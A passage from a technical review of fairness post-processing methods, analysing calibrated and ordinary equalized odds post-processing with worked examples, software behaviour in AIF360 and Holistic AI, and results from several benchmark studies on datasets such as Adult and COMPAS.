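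AIF360's documentation adds to the confusion by saying that the tool's new labels "satisfy equalized odds constraints, while preserving calibration". The constraint applies to mean scores. The labels come from applying a threshold to those scores afterwards, so even the targeted error rate can remain unequal. The page for a second version of the tool in AIF360 explains more clearly that the user can choose one of three cost constraints and that the program randomly returns the group's base rate. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, reviewed the documentation of 20 bias mitigation tools. They found that the documentation for AIF360's calibrated equalized odds neither described the general approach nor stated what fairness it guarantees.

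Calibrated scores can still lead to decisions that satisfy equalized odds. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) applied one threshold to everyone's scores. They required the scores to be calibrated, but required equal error rates only of the resulting decisions. Such scores exist if some decision rule has equal error rates in both groups and is correct often enough in each. With a threshold of 0.5, more than half of the "no" decisions and at least half of the "yes" decisions must be correct in each group.

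The recruitment data meet this test. If the service moved a tenth of the high-scoring men to the lower score and a fifteenth of the low-scoring women to the higher one, the men's scores would be 0.8 and about 0.23, and the women's would be 0.6 and 0.1. These scores would be calibrated, and a threshold of 0.5 would give both groups a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.1. The mean scores of high earners would still differ, at about 0.57 for men and 0.4 for women, which is consistent with Theorem 1.

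## What the calibrated variant does to the measures it does not target

In the recruitment example, withholding half of the men's predictions closes the 0.10 gap in generalized false negative rates. It also raises the men's generalized false positive rate, which is the average score of men who are not high earners, from 0.267 to 0.333. The women's rate stays at 0.125, so the gap in false positive rates grows from about 0.14 to 0.21.

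Calibration makes a group's two error rates rise together. Once the false negative rates match, the remaining gap depends only on their shared value and on the base-rate odds, μ / (1 − μ):

false positive gap = shared false negative rate × difference in base-rate odds

The base-rate odds are 0.667 for men and 0.25 for women, so the gap is 0.5 × 0.417, or about 0.21.

### The three experiments of 2017

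Pleiss and colleagues compared the method with equalized odds post-processing on three datasets, using a different constraint for each. To apply equalized odds post-processing to scores, they replaced randomly chosen scores with one minus the score, so that 0.8 became 0.2. They plotted the resulting error rates but did not list the numbers.

The first experiment used the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. It required equal generalized false negative rates for women and men, which a recruiter might want to avoid underestimating women's salaries. The researchers averaged the results of a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine. Withholding some of the men's predictions equalized the false negative rates and kept the scores roughly calibrated, but it widened the false positive gap, as in the invented example. Equalized odds post-processing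 approximately matched both error rates, but the women's scores were no longer calibrated.

The second experiment involved predicting heart conditions in 906 adults, with middle-aged people and seniors as the two groups. The constraint was the weighted cost described in the previous section. The two groups' costs were nearly equal from the start, so the method changed little. Pleiss and colleagues thought the calibrated variant might be viable in this case, but not in the other two. This is weak evidence for the method, because there was hardly any gap to close and the researchers fitted the adjustment on only about 90 people.

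Equal weighted costs also leave the groups with different kinds of mistakes. With this cost and calibrated scores, the groups end up with the same mean squared error, and each group's error rates follow from it:

false positive rate = mean squared error / (1 − μ)

false negative rate = mean squared error / μ

Suppose 40 percent of middle-aged people and 60 percent of seniors had a heart condition, and the mean squared error was 0.15 in both groups. The generalized false positive rate would be 0.25 for middle-aged people and 0.375 for seniors, and the generalized false negative rate would be 0.375 for middle-aged people and 0.25 for seniors. Seniors would therefore have higher average risk scores than middle-aged people, both among those with the condition and among those without it.

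In their third experiment, Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalize generalized false positive rates between black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, but no solution existed. They concluded that calibration was "completely incompatible with any error-rate constraints" in this case. This can be roughly checked with ProPublica's counts by giving each defendant a score equal to the reoffending rate among people of the same race with the same rating, high or low risk. The generalized false positive rate is 0.48 for black defendants but cannot exceed 0.39, the base rate, for white defendants. Equalizing generalized false negative rates also fails, because the rate is 0.55 for white defendants and cannot exceed 0.49 for black defendants.

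However, the weighted cost from the heart experiment can be equalized on these counts by withholding about 62 percent of white defendants' predictions. Calibration therefore ruled out equalizing either error rate alone, but allowed equalizing at least one weighted combination of the two.

### Does the other gap have to widen?

Pleiss and colleagues wrote that equalizing a single error rate "will necessarily increase disparity with respect to the other error". This holds in the recruitment example and their income experiment, but not in general.

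Suppose the recruitment service compares two age groups instead. Half of the older candidates and 30 percent of the younger ones are high earners, but the model predicts better for the younger group. The generalized false negative rate is 0.4 for older candidates and 0.2 for younger ones. If the scores are calibrated, the generalized false positive rates must be 0.4 for older candidates and about 0.086 for younger ones, a gap of about 0.31.

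Equalizing the false negative rates requires withholding a share α = (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.4 of the younger group's predictions. This raises the group's false negative rate to 0.4, which closes the false negative gap, and its false positive rate to about 0.171, which narrows the false positive gap from 0.31 to 0.23.

Withholding predictions from a group always raises both of its generalized error rates. The younger candidates had lower rates of both kinds than the older candidates, so both increases narrowed the gaps between the groups. The men in the original example had a lower false negative rate than the women but a higher false positive rate, so the increase in their false positive rate widened that gap.

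A general condition follows from the link between the two error rates. Let c be the higher of the two original false negative rates and l the lower. Equalizing them widens the false positive gap exactly when:

(base-rate odds of the group losing predictions) / (base-rate odds of the other group) > 2c / (c + l)

The right-hand side is always at least 1 and at most 2, so the gap narrows whenever the group losing predictions has the lower base rate and widens whenever its base-rate odds are more than twice the other group's. In the comparison of men and women, the ratio of odds is 2.67 and the cutoff is 1.11, so the gap widens. In the comparison of age groups, the ratio is 0.43 and the cutoff is 1.33, so the gap narrows.

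The false positive gap can also narrow when the group losing predictions has a slightly higher base rate. With base rates of 0.42 and 0.40 and false negative rates of 0.3 and 0.5, equalizing the false negative rates reduces the false positive gap from about 0.12 to 0.03. The original gaps in this example came mostly from the model predicting better for one group than the other, and withholding predictions reduces that difference. If the scores explain the same share of the variation in outcomes in both groups, the gaps come entirely from base rates, and equalizing one error rate always widens the other gap. If a developer equalizes false positive rates instead, the same condition applies with false positive rates in place of c and l and the ratio of odds inverted.

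The age example is consistent with Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity, described in the previous section. If the age groups are the same size, the weighted total of the two gaps rises from 0.027 to 0.033, even though both gaps shrink or disappear. The total rises because the two gaps partly cancelled out before withholding. High earners had higher scores in the younger group and everyone else had higher scores in the older group, and the identity gives opposite signs to gaps that run in opposite directions.

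### From scores to decisions

These results all concern average scores. Suppose recruiters offer a higher salary to everyone who scores at least 0.5. The men whose original scores were withheld now have a score of 0.4, so none of them gets the offer. A threshold of 0.3 would have produced the same decisions as 0.5 before withholding, because nobody scored between 0.2 and 0.8. After withholding, a threshold of 0.3 gives all of these men the offer.

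| | Women | Men before | Men after, threshold 0.5 | Men after, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.143 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| TPR | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| FPR | 0.036 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.556 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Error rate | 0.114 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the men's TPR halves. The TPR gap goes from about 0.10 in the men's favor to 0.24 in the women's favor, even though the generalized false negative rates are now equal. The gap in selection rates shrinks from 0.19 to 0.02, so an auditor who checked only selection rates would see a clear improvement.

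The generalized and ordinary rates diverge because generalized rates use average scores, while ordinary rates use a threshold of 0.5. A high-earning man's score of 0.4 counts as 0.4 in the average, but at the threshold it counts as a "no", just as a score of 0 would. This is also why withholding raises the men's generalized false positive rate but halves their ordinary one. It gives more of the men who are not high earners moderate scores, but leaves fewer of them above the threshold.

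At this threshold, withholding changes a random half of the men's "yes" decisions to "no". Equalized odds post-processing makes the same kind of change, but chooses the share from the decisions' TPR and FPR. To equalize TPRs here, the service would need to change only one in seven of the men's "yes" decisions. The calibrated variant changes half of them because it chooses the share to match average scores.

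How the predictive values change depends on whether the base rate is above or below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the men who keep a "yes" are a random sample of those who had one, so their PPV stays at 0.80. The negative predictive value falls because the men who lose a "yes" include many high earners. At a threshold of 0.3, the negative predictive value stays the same because the men who keep a "no" are a random sample of those who had one. The PPV falls to 0.50, the average score of everyone who now gets a "yes". Canetti and colleagues warn more generally that turning calibrated scores into decisions "loses information" in different ways for different groups, so group membership can matter again even if the scores mean the same thing for everyone.

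A developer who cares about errors in decisions therefore has to constrain the decisions, as Reich and Vijaykumar did. On the COMPAS data, they equalized the error rates of risk classifications for black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found no solution on COMPAS because they required black and white defendants who did not reoffend to have equal average scores.

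### When selection rates move apart

The effect on selection rates follows a simple rule. If the base rate of the group losing predictions is below the threshold, everyone whose prediction is withheld gets a "no":

new selection rate = (1 − α) × old selection rate

If the base rate is at or above the threshold, they all get a "yes":

new selection rate = (1 − α) × old selection rate + α

The same two formulas give the new TPR and FPR. The other group's rates do not change.

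Selection rates therefore move apart if the group losing predictions already had the lower selection rate and its base rate is below the threshold, or if it had the higher selection rate and its base rate is at or above the threshold. In the remaining cases the rates first converge, but the gap ends up wider than it began if the group's selection rate moves by more than twice the original gap. The men's selection rate fell by 0.167, less than twice the original gap of 0.190, so the gap shrank. Their TPR fell by 0.333, more than twice the original gap of 0.095, so that gap grew.

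The choice of constraint affects which of these cases arises. Equalizing false negative rates usually means withholding predictions from the group with the higher base rate, which often also has the higher selection rate. If the threshold is above that group's base rate, the two groups' selection rates tend to converge at first. Equalizing false positive rates usually means withholding predictions from the group with the lower base rate, and at the same threshold that group's selection rate falls further behind.

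A weighted cost can also make decisions much less equal. In the COMPAS calculation above, equalizing the weighted cost meant withholding about 62 percent of white defendants' predictions. Their base rate is 0.39, so with a threshold of 0.5 every withheld defendant would be rated low risk:

| | Black defendants | White defendants before | White defendants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 59% | 35% | 13% |
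| FPR | 45% | 23% | 9% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 80% |

The scores would be calibrated and have the same mean squared error in both groups, but the gaps in selection rates, false positive rates and false negative rates would all grow. White defendants already had the lower false positive rate and the higher false negative rate, and withholding lowers the first and raises the second.

When a group's base rate is close to the threshold, a small change in that rate can reverse the ratings of members whose predictions are withheld. In ProPublica's data, the base rate for black defendants is 0.51, so a black defendant whose prediction was withheld would be rated high-risk. At a base rate of 0.49, the same defendant would be rated low-risk. Barenstein's correction to the reoffending rate probably puts the base rate for black defendants below 0.5, so correcting the data could reverse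 the rating of every black defendant whose prediction was withheld.

A similar problem may affect comparisons of fairness methods. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) found that the calibrated variant behaved more variably than the other post-processing methods it tested. One of its datasets covers incomes in Utah, and the positive outcome is earning more than the median, so about half of people have it. If the base rate is slightly above 0.5 for men and slightly below it for women, a threshold of 0.5 turns withheld predictions into "yes" for men and "no" for women. This may explain some of the variation.

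### How the software applies the threshold

The code in an older release of AIF360 (2018) calculates α from average scores alone, without using the decision threshold. After withholding, it gives a "yes" to everyone who scores at least 0.5, unless the user sets another threshold. AIF360's current documentation lists the same default.

The older release also relabels the group whose scores it leaves unchanged. If a developer had used a threshold of 0.3 with the original model but left the tool at its default of 0.5, both groups would get new decisions at 0.5. A before-and-after comparison would then combine the effect of withholding with the effect of the new threshold.

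Setting a random seed, which developers often do to make results repeatable, causes another problem in this release because the code restarts the random number generator each time the tool makes predictions. A recruitment service that ran the tool on one man at a time would get the same random number each time, so with α at 0.5 it would withhold either every man's prediction or none, instead of about half.

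Two libraries can also give opposite results for the same setting. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.bias.mitigation.postprocessing.calibrated_eq_odds_postprocessing* has the same default threshold, but its "weighted" option uses the heart experiment's cost. In the recruitment example, it therefore withholds all the women's predictions, whereas the older AIF360 code withholds half of the men's. At a threshold of 0.5, the TPR is 0.33 for men and 0.57 for women with AIF360's option, and 0.67 for men and zero for women with Holistic AI's.

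Neither Holistic AI's code nor the older AIF360 release checks whether a solution exists, so trying to equalize false positive rates in the example would also give every woman a "no" and widen the gap in selection rates from 0.19 to 0.33.

A developer may not notice any of this from the tool's built-in evaluation. AIF360's version for scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, provides scores and labels through separate functions, and its evaluation reports only the gap in the cost the user chose to equalize. For the men and women in the example, that gap would be zero in expectation, while the TPR gap in the labels would be 0.24. Defrance and colleagues classified AIF360's calibrated tool as having no fairness guarantee and noted that it did not seem to improve fairness on the Adult dataset. The mismatch between scores and labels is one possible reason.

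### A user who saw both gaps grow

In a public issue in the repository for Pleiss and colleagues' code, a user reported that the calibrated method had increased the gaps in both false positives and false negatives, even with the "weighted" option. The user's figures were:

| | Group 0, before and after | Group 1 before | Group 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.740 | 0.741 |
| "FP rate" | 0.095 | 0.052 | 0.035 |
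| "FN rate" | 0.203 | 0.208 | 0.224 |

The false positive gap grew from 0.043 to 0.060 and the false negative gap from 0.005 to 0.021, but these are not the rates that the method equalizes. In each column, the accuracy and the two error figures add up to 1, apart from rounding, so the user must have divided the number of errors by the number of people in the group instead of by the number with each actual outcome. The figures also appear to describe yes-or-no decisions, while the method constrains average scores.

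The changes match what thresholding would produce if some of group 1's predictions were replaced with its base rate and that rate was below the threshold. Some of the group's "yes" decisions became "no", which reduced false positives and added false negatives. Group 1 already had fewer false positives and slightly more false negatives than group 0, so both gaps grew. The report is an example of how this can happen, but a single run with these figures is not enough to establish that the code failed to equalize its chosen cost, or to estimate how often users should expect the same result.

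## What benchmarks on real data found

Benchmarks help show how often the side effects described above occur in practice by running many fairness methods on the same datasets and comparing the gaps between groups before and after. In benchmarks published since 2022, equalized odds post-processing usually reduced gaps in error rates and often reduced the demographic parity gap too. The calibrated variant did less well. Few benchmarks measured whether predictive values or calibration differed between groups, so they provide little evidence about the side effects that the theorems show are unavoidable.

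### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022, revised 2023) ran what was then the broadest comparison in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They used five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit records, a Portuguese bank's marketing data and a US medical survey. Because some datasets have two protected attributes, this made eight tasks. For each task they trained seven kinds of model, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, and they repeated every combination 50 times, each with a new random split of the data.

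The study tested 17 method settings, including equalized odds post-processing and three versions of the calibrated variant, which equalized false negative rates, false positive rates or a weighted cost. All four ran on AIF360. The fairness measures were the demographic parity gap, the TPR gap, the average of the TPR and FPR gaps, and the gap in overall error rates. A change counted as an improvement only if it was statistically significant across the 50 runs.

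Across all 17 settings, fairness improved in 46 percent of scenarios, where a scenario is one combination of task, model and measure. The weighted calibrated variant improved fairness least often, in 23 percent of scenarios. Equalized odds post-processing was one of seven settings that improved fairness in more than half of scenarios.

Chen and colleagues also ranked the settings from 1 (smallest gap) to 17 for each combination of task and model, then averaged the ranks:

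| Mean rank on | Equalized odds post-processing | Calibrated, false negatives | Calibrated, false positives | Calibrated, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 6 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| TPR gap | 5 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Average of TPR and FPR gaps | 4 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Gap in overall error rates | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The mean ranks are averages over 56 combinations, so a mean rank of 14 does not mean fourteenth place. On the first three measures, the weighted calibrated variant had the worst mean rank of all 17 settings. On the gap in overall error rates, it tied for best with equalized odds post-processing and one other method.

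Equalized odds post-processing was among the three methods that most often reduced predictive performance. Its mean rank for accuracy was 9, compared with 6 for the weighted calibrated variant.

The researchers judged fairness and performance together by comparing each method with a crude alternative, which replaces a random share of a model's predictions with the more common outcome. This shrinks most gaps but makes the model less useful, so a worthwhile method should do better. The weighted calibrated variant either beat this alternative or improved both fairness and performance in only 13 percent of cases. It made both worse in 68 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for all methods together. These percentages exclude the gap in overall error rates because the crude alternative does not reliably shrink it. That gap was the only measure on which the weighted variant did well.

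The most successful method had the best trade-off in only 30 percent of scenarios, and equalized odds post-processing had it in 4 percent. Such comparisons also depend on the model each method starts from. A later section covers how Cruz and Hardt addressed this problem.

### Why the calibrated variant did badly

Chen and colleagues suggest that targeting one measure worsens the others, but this cannot fully explain the results. The version that equalizes false negative rates also did poorly on the TPR gap, which is the same quantity measured on decisions.

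The difference between scores and decisions, described in the previous section, probably explains much of this. In Adult, 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women have high incomes, so equalizing the generalized false negative rates usually means withholding men's predictions. As in the recruitment example, this can push the men's TPR well below the women's. In the German data, 70 percent of people have good credit, so at a threshold of 0.5 a withheld prediction would usually become a "yes" instead of a "no". The same setting can therefore move decisions in opposite directions on different datasets.

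Poor calibration may also have contributed. The method requires calibrated scores, but Chen and colleagues describe no step that calibrates them. In the older AIF360 code, the weighted and false negative settings have the same effect if scores are calibrated, yet their mean ranks in this benchmark differed by 3 or more on every measure. Either the scores were not well calibrated or the researchers used a release that defines the weighted cost differently. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about what happens when a developer applies the AIF360 tool to an ordinary model, but weaker evidence about the method under the conditions that Pleiss and colleagues set.

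Results were also uneven across datasets. The false negative setting had the best trade-off in 57 percent of scenarios on the bank marketing data, more than any other method, but in at most 3 percent on the other seven tasks.

### Which measures moved together

Chen and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between changes in each pair of their four measures across all 938 combinations of method, task and model. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the combinations by the change in either measure gives the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

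| Pair of measures | Correlation | Same pattern in how many of 56 task-model pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TPR gap and average of TPR and FPR gaps | 0.906 | 56 |
| Demographic parity gap and average of TPR and FPR gaps | 0.865 | 55 |
| Demographic parity gap and TPR gap | 0.688 | 34 |
| Overall error gap and demographic parity gap | −0.154 | 10 |
| Overall error gap and average of TPR and FPR gaps | −0.218 | 8 |
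| Overall error gap and TPR gap | −0.263 | 16 |

The first correlation is high partly because the TPR gap makes up half of the average. All six correlations pool results from 17 settings, some of which target selection rates directly, so they do not isolate the effect of equalizing error rates.

A model can close the gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR by becoming less informative, but this doesn't necessarily close the gap in overall error rates. For example, a model that predicts "no" for everyone in Adult has the same selection rate, TPR and FPR for men and women. But it is wrong about 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women, a gap of 20 percentage points.

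Results for a single method also depended on which fairness measure it targeted. Reject option classification changes decisions near the threshold in favor of the disadvantaged group. When Chen and colleagues set it to reduce the demographic parity gap, that gap and accuracy both worsened in 1.3 percent of cases, while the average of the TPR and FPR gaps and accuracy both worsened in 22.6 percent. When they set it to reduce that average instead, the figures were 32.0 percent for demographic parity and 17.3 percent for the average.

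### Why demographic parity often improves too

After equalized odds post-processing, the demographic parity gap equals the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), where the groups share the same TPR and FPR. Post-processing therefore widens the gap only if the original gap was smaller than this. Ordinary models trained on these datasets tend to start with a much larger gap, so post-processing usually narrows it.

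In ProPublica's COMPAS counts, for example, the gap in high-risk ratings before post-processing is 24 percentage points, twice the 12-point difference in base rates. Post-processing brings TPR minus FPR to about 0.24 in both groups, which reduces the gap to about 0.24 × 12, or 3 points. But it also triples the PPV gap, as an earlier section showed. A benchmark that measures only selection rates and error rates would show the improvements and miss the larger PPV gap.

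The starting gap is large because the group with the higher base rate also tends to have a higher TPR and FPR. A model that applies one threshold to everyone usually gives high scores to more of that group's members, whatever their true outcome. Suppose a model of Adult has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.08 for men, and a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.02 for women. It selects about 24 percent of men and 7 percent of women, a gap of 17 points. After post-processing, the gap can be at most 0.48 × 20, or about 10 points.

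Benchmarks that start from unadjusted models rarely test cases where selection rates are already equal, as in the second hiring example. A developer in that position can't rely on the correlation of 0.865.

### Models trained on private synthetic data

In 2026, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested which of eight fairness methods still worked on models trained with synthetic records instead of real ones. Organizations use synthetic records to share data without exposing individuals. The study's generators are differentially private, meaning they add enough random noise that changing one person's record barely affects the output. This noise can make a model less accurate and less fair.

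The researchers used Adult, COMPAS, income data from Utah and a fully simulated dataset, with three kinds of model, 12 levels of privacy and 20 repetitions. Only the training data came from the generators. They set aside 20 percent of the original records to fit the post-processing methods and another 20 percent to test every model. The measured gaps therefore describe decisions about real people, except in the simulated dataset.

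Equalized odds post-processing and reject option classification gave the most reliable results. Both reduced the TPR gap and the demographic parity gap at most privacy levels, with a limited loss of accuracy. The calibrated variant's results varied. It sometimes preserved more accuracy than the others, but it could improve one fairness measure and leave another almost unchanged. The methods ranked in the same order when the researchers fitted the post-processing on synthetic records.

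Their results for all eight methods together depended on the fairness measure. Compared with models trained on synthetic data without correction, the TPR gap fell by an average of 0.119 and the demographic parity gap by 0.088, and each shrank in almost three-quarters of comparisons. The gap in accuracy between groups grew by an average of 0.020 and shrank in only 40 percent of comparisons. This pooled result matches the pattern in Chen and colleagues' correlations, although Angelozzi and Arcolezi describe equalized odds post-processing as reducing all three gaps.

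They also concluded that post-processing outperformed the other two kinds of method, beating pre-processing in 73 percent of comparisons and training-time methods in 79 percent. Each comparison used the better of equalized odds post-processing and reject option classification and left out the calibrated variant, so the conclusion does not cover it.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi plotted the results for models trained on the original data but did not list the numbers. They used these results as a reference for the best each method could achieve without privacy noise. With AIM, the better of their two synthetic-data generators, several methods moved toward that reference but did not always reach it. With MST, the other generator, predictive performance stayed well below the reference even when privacy was weak. Their ranking of the methods is based on the synthetic-data runs, so it is only indirect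 evidence about models trained on real records.

The benchmark is also limited because it measures TPRs but not FPRs or calibration. It therefore covers only one of the two rates that equalized odds post-processing tries to equalize, and it does not show whether the calibrated variant preserved calibration.

### Recalibrating scores and moving thresholds

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, measured calibration alongside error rates. All their patients are simulated, so the results cannot show how large the gaps are in real hospitals. But the experiment separates the effects of two corrections that developers often combine.

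The researchers generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, did this three times, and trained a model in each of the 48 runs to predict who had the disease. They grouped patients by type of health insurance and recalibrated the scores separately for each group, using a weighted form of Platt scaling. They then chose a threshold for each group to minimize the equalized odds gap while keeping overall accuracy at or above 96 percent of its original level. They fitted both corrections on one part of the data and measured the results on another.

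| | Original model | After recalibration | After recalibration and group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean equalized odds gap | 0.509 | 0.518 | 0.224 |
| Runs in which the gap shrank | – | 19 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Mean calibration error | 0.064 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Runs in which calibration improved | – | 33 of 48 | 33 of 48 |

Recalibration improved calibration in about two-thirds of runs but had no clear average effect on the equalized odds gap. The gap grew in 28 runs, shrank in 19 and stayed the same in one. The average change was 0.009, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.024. Group thresholds reduced the gap in every run, by an average of 0.285 compared with the original model.

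The two corrections affect decisions in similar ways but have different aims. Platt scaling normally keeps the order of scores within a group, so if the cutoff for a "yes" stays fixed, rescaling a group's scores has the same effect on its decisions as moving its threshold. Recalibration adjusts the scores to make the probabilities accurate, and the resulting threshold shift may or may not bring the groups' error rates closer. The second step chooses thresholds based on the error rates and leaves the scores unchanged, so calibration error is identical in the last two columns.

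Roy and colleagues conclude that better calibration is not evidence of more equal error rates. Reporting only calibration error would have made recalibration look like a success. Their experiment does not exactly test either equalized odds post-processing or its calibrated variant. Recalibration does not withhold predictions, as the calibrated variant does. Fixed thresholds without randomization usually cannot equalize both error rates, which helps explain why an average gap of 0.224 remained.

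### Corrections that widen the gap they target

A method can also fail on the measure it targets. Narla applied Fairlearn's post-processing tool in eight evaluations that drew on seven independent data sources, once with a demographic parity constraint and once with an equalized odds constraint. Narla mostly scored each constraint on its own measure, so the main results show how often a constraint worked at all and are not direct evidence that improving one measure harms another.

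With the equalized odds constraint, the equalized odds gap shrank in 15 of 21 combinations of dataset and model and grew in the other six. The largest reductions were on law school data, where the gap for one model fell from 0.528 to 0.007. Two of the eight evaluations used these law school records, so the 15 reductions are not all independent.

Post-processing worked worst on models that were already close to fair. The equalized odds gap grew in five of the six models where it started below 0.05. Three of those six were trained on a separate credit card dataset outside the main count. With the demographic parity constraint, the demographic parity gap grew in three of the four cases where it started below 0.05, but shrank in nine of the 14 where it started above 0.2.

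Chance explains part of this. Even if two groups have the same true TPR, their measured TPRs will differ. With a TPR of 0.6 and 200 qualified people in each group, the typical difference is about 4 percentage points. A correction cannot reliably bring the measured gap below that level, so a gap that starts near zero will probably grow.

Fairlearn's tool also changed how many people the models flagged. The original models used a standard threshold, while Narla set the tool to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives the rarer outcome more weight. On loans to agricultural businesses, one model originally predicted default for about 2 percent of each type of business. Under the demographic parity constraint, it predicted default for 16 to 19 percent, although only 5 percent defaulted. Higher rates leave more room for a gap, and the demographic parity gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031, even though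 the ratio between partnerships and corporations improved from 0.65 to 1.04. Narla did not test an unconstrained model with the same objective, so the results do not show how much of the change came from the fairness constraint and how much from the new objective.

Narla sensibly recommends measuring the original gap before applying a constraint, but the 0.05 cutoff is based on four cases from two lending datasets.

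### Small groups

In Narla's results for COMPAS, one model had an equalized odds gap of 1.000, the largest possible, before any correction. The test data contained 1,235 defendants, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The equalized odds gap compares the most extreme groups, however small they are, and an error rate calculated from one person can only be 0 or 1. Excluding these two groups, the only ones with fewer than 30 members, reduced the gap to 0.296.

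Including small groups can also change whether a correction appears to narrow or widen a gap. On US census income data, the demographic parity constraint appeared to widen one model's gap from 0.301 to 0.348. Among groups with at least 30 people in the test data, it narrowed the gap from 0.301 to 0.114. When Narla applied this minimum to both datasets, corrections succeeded for 13 of the 14 models with large original gaps, up from nine.

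A minimum group size makes the measurement steadier but leaves the smallest groups out of the audit, and 30 people is still very few. Roy and colleagues simulated how often a standard statistical test would detect a true gap of 0.05 in error rates. The test detected the gap 9 percent of the time with 500 people in each group and 73 percent with 8,000. When an audit finds no significant gap for a small group, that is often very little evidence that no gap exists.

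A group's TPR depends only on its members with the positive outcome, so it is often based on fewer people than the whole group. *FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) compared 12 fairness techniques, including both methods discussed here, on seven health datasets. One covers 878 sepsis patients, and the outcome to predict is death. About 350 of the patients are women, of whom about 14 died. The study split datasets of this size into five parts and tested on one part at a time, which leaves about three women who died in each test. With three people, the TPR can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Averaging the five results can hide gaps between groups, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so the study also reports how much each measure varied across the parts.

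Small groups can fare badly even when the dataset is large. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six other post-processing methods on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The model predicts which students will complete their program, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts. The methods moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the gaps, and small, marginalized groups remained poorly served. Two of the implementations used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged, and so favored groups that were already better off. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the measures on an institution's dashboard converge while the errors that groups actually experience stay the same or get worse.

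### Thresholds fitted on the training data

Narla fitted the thresholds on the same records used to train the model, as Fairlearn's documented examples do. This is a particular problem for random forests, which can memorize their training data. Narla's forests correctly classified 100 percent of the training records in the student performance data and 99.6 percent in a medical survey.

A model that makes no mistakes on a set of records satisfies equalized odds on those records, even if it violates equalized odds on others. Post-processing fitted to those records therefore has no error gap to correct. A demographic parity constraint fails for a related reason. A random forest gives more extreme scores to records it has memorized than to new people, so thresholds that equalize selection rates on the memorized records may not equalize them for new people.

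Narla repeated the demographic parity test for these two random forests with thresholds fitted on a quarter of the training data that the model had not seen:

| Random forest's demographic parity gap | Original model | Thresholds fitted on training records | Original model, repeated test | Thresholds fitted on unseen records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student performance | 0.235 | 0.363 | 0.235 | 0.007 |
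| Medical survey | 0.089 | 0.253 | 0.086 | 0.037 |

In both cases the constraint went from widening the gap to narrowing it. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, which memorize less, the constraint narrowed the gap less when the thresholds were set on unseen records than when they were set on training records, in all four comparisons. Setting records aside leaves fewer for training the model, and the thresholds depend on a smaller sample.

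Narla did not repeat this check for the equalized odds constraint, but the results suggest the same weakness. The equalized odds gap grew for three of the five random forests, although two of those cases also involved very small groups. On the law school data, the constraint cut the gap by 89 and 97 percent for the other two models but only 10 percent for the random forest.

Some of the disagreement between benchmarks may also come from which data they used to fit the post-processing. Angelozzi and Arcolezi, as well as Roy and colleagues, fitted their thresholds or flip probabilities on records that were not used to train the model, and both groups found large, consistent reductions in error-rate gaps. Chen and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set. If they fitted post-processing on the training set, their results may understate how well equalized odds post-processing can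 work for models that memorize their training data.

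## Who loses when group rates are equalized

In the hiring example, 400 qualified applicants in group A had offers, and equalized odds post-processing withdraws an average of 87.5 of those offers. The group's TPR is the same whichever of the 400 lose their offers. Group rates are averages, so a rule can satisfy equalized odds exactly and still treat very similar people very differently.

Individual fairness is the principle that a decision maker should treat similar people alike. A common formal version limits how quickly the chance of a "yes" may change from one person to the next:

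difference in chance of a "yes" ≤ L × distance between the two people

The distance measures how different the two people are in relevant respects, and L is a fixed number. Someone has to choose both, and people disagree about which differences are relevant.

### Equal scores, unequal chances

A coin flip can lead to different outcomes for two people with the same classifier output. Two applicants from A with the same file and the same original "yes" each have a 7/32 chance of losing it, so one may get the job while the other is rejected. The formula above permits this because their chances were equal before the flip, though the rejected applicant may not find that a satisfying justification.

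Group-specific rules also give people with the same original decision different chances of final acceptance. An accepted applicant from B always keeps the offer, while one from A may lose it, even though accepted applicants from A are more likely to be qualified (80 percent against 60 percent).

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) found more extreme cases in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, when they reworked Hardt and colleagues' credit score study with scores from 0 to 100. Their equalized odds rule gives every white applicant who scores between 25 and 50 a 50 percent chance of a loan, even though an applicant at 25 is 6.6 times more likely to default than one at 49.5. An applicant at 24.5 is almost exactly as risky as one at 25 but has no chance of a loan.

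Black applicants who score between 23.5 and 85 have a 97.2 percent chance. No white applicant can get that chance at any score, and no black applicant can get a 50 percent chance. Small and colleagues consider this a separate kind of unfairness. They propose a condition called equalized individual odds, which requires every chance available in one group to be available in the others. The condition is weak because the groups can still need very different scores for the same chance.

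### A smoother lottery

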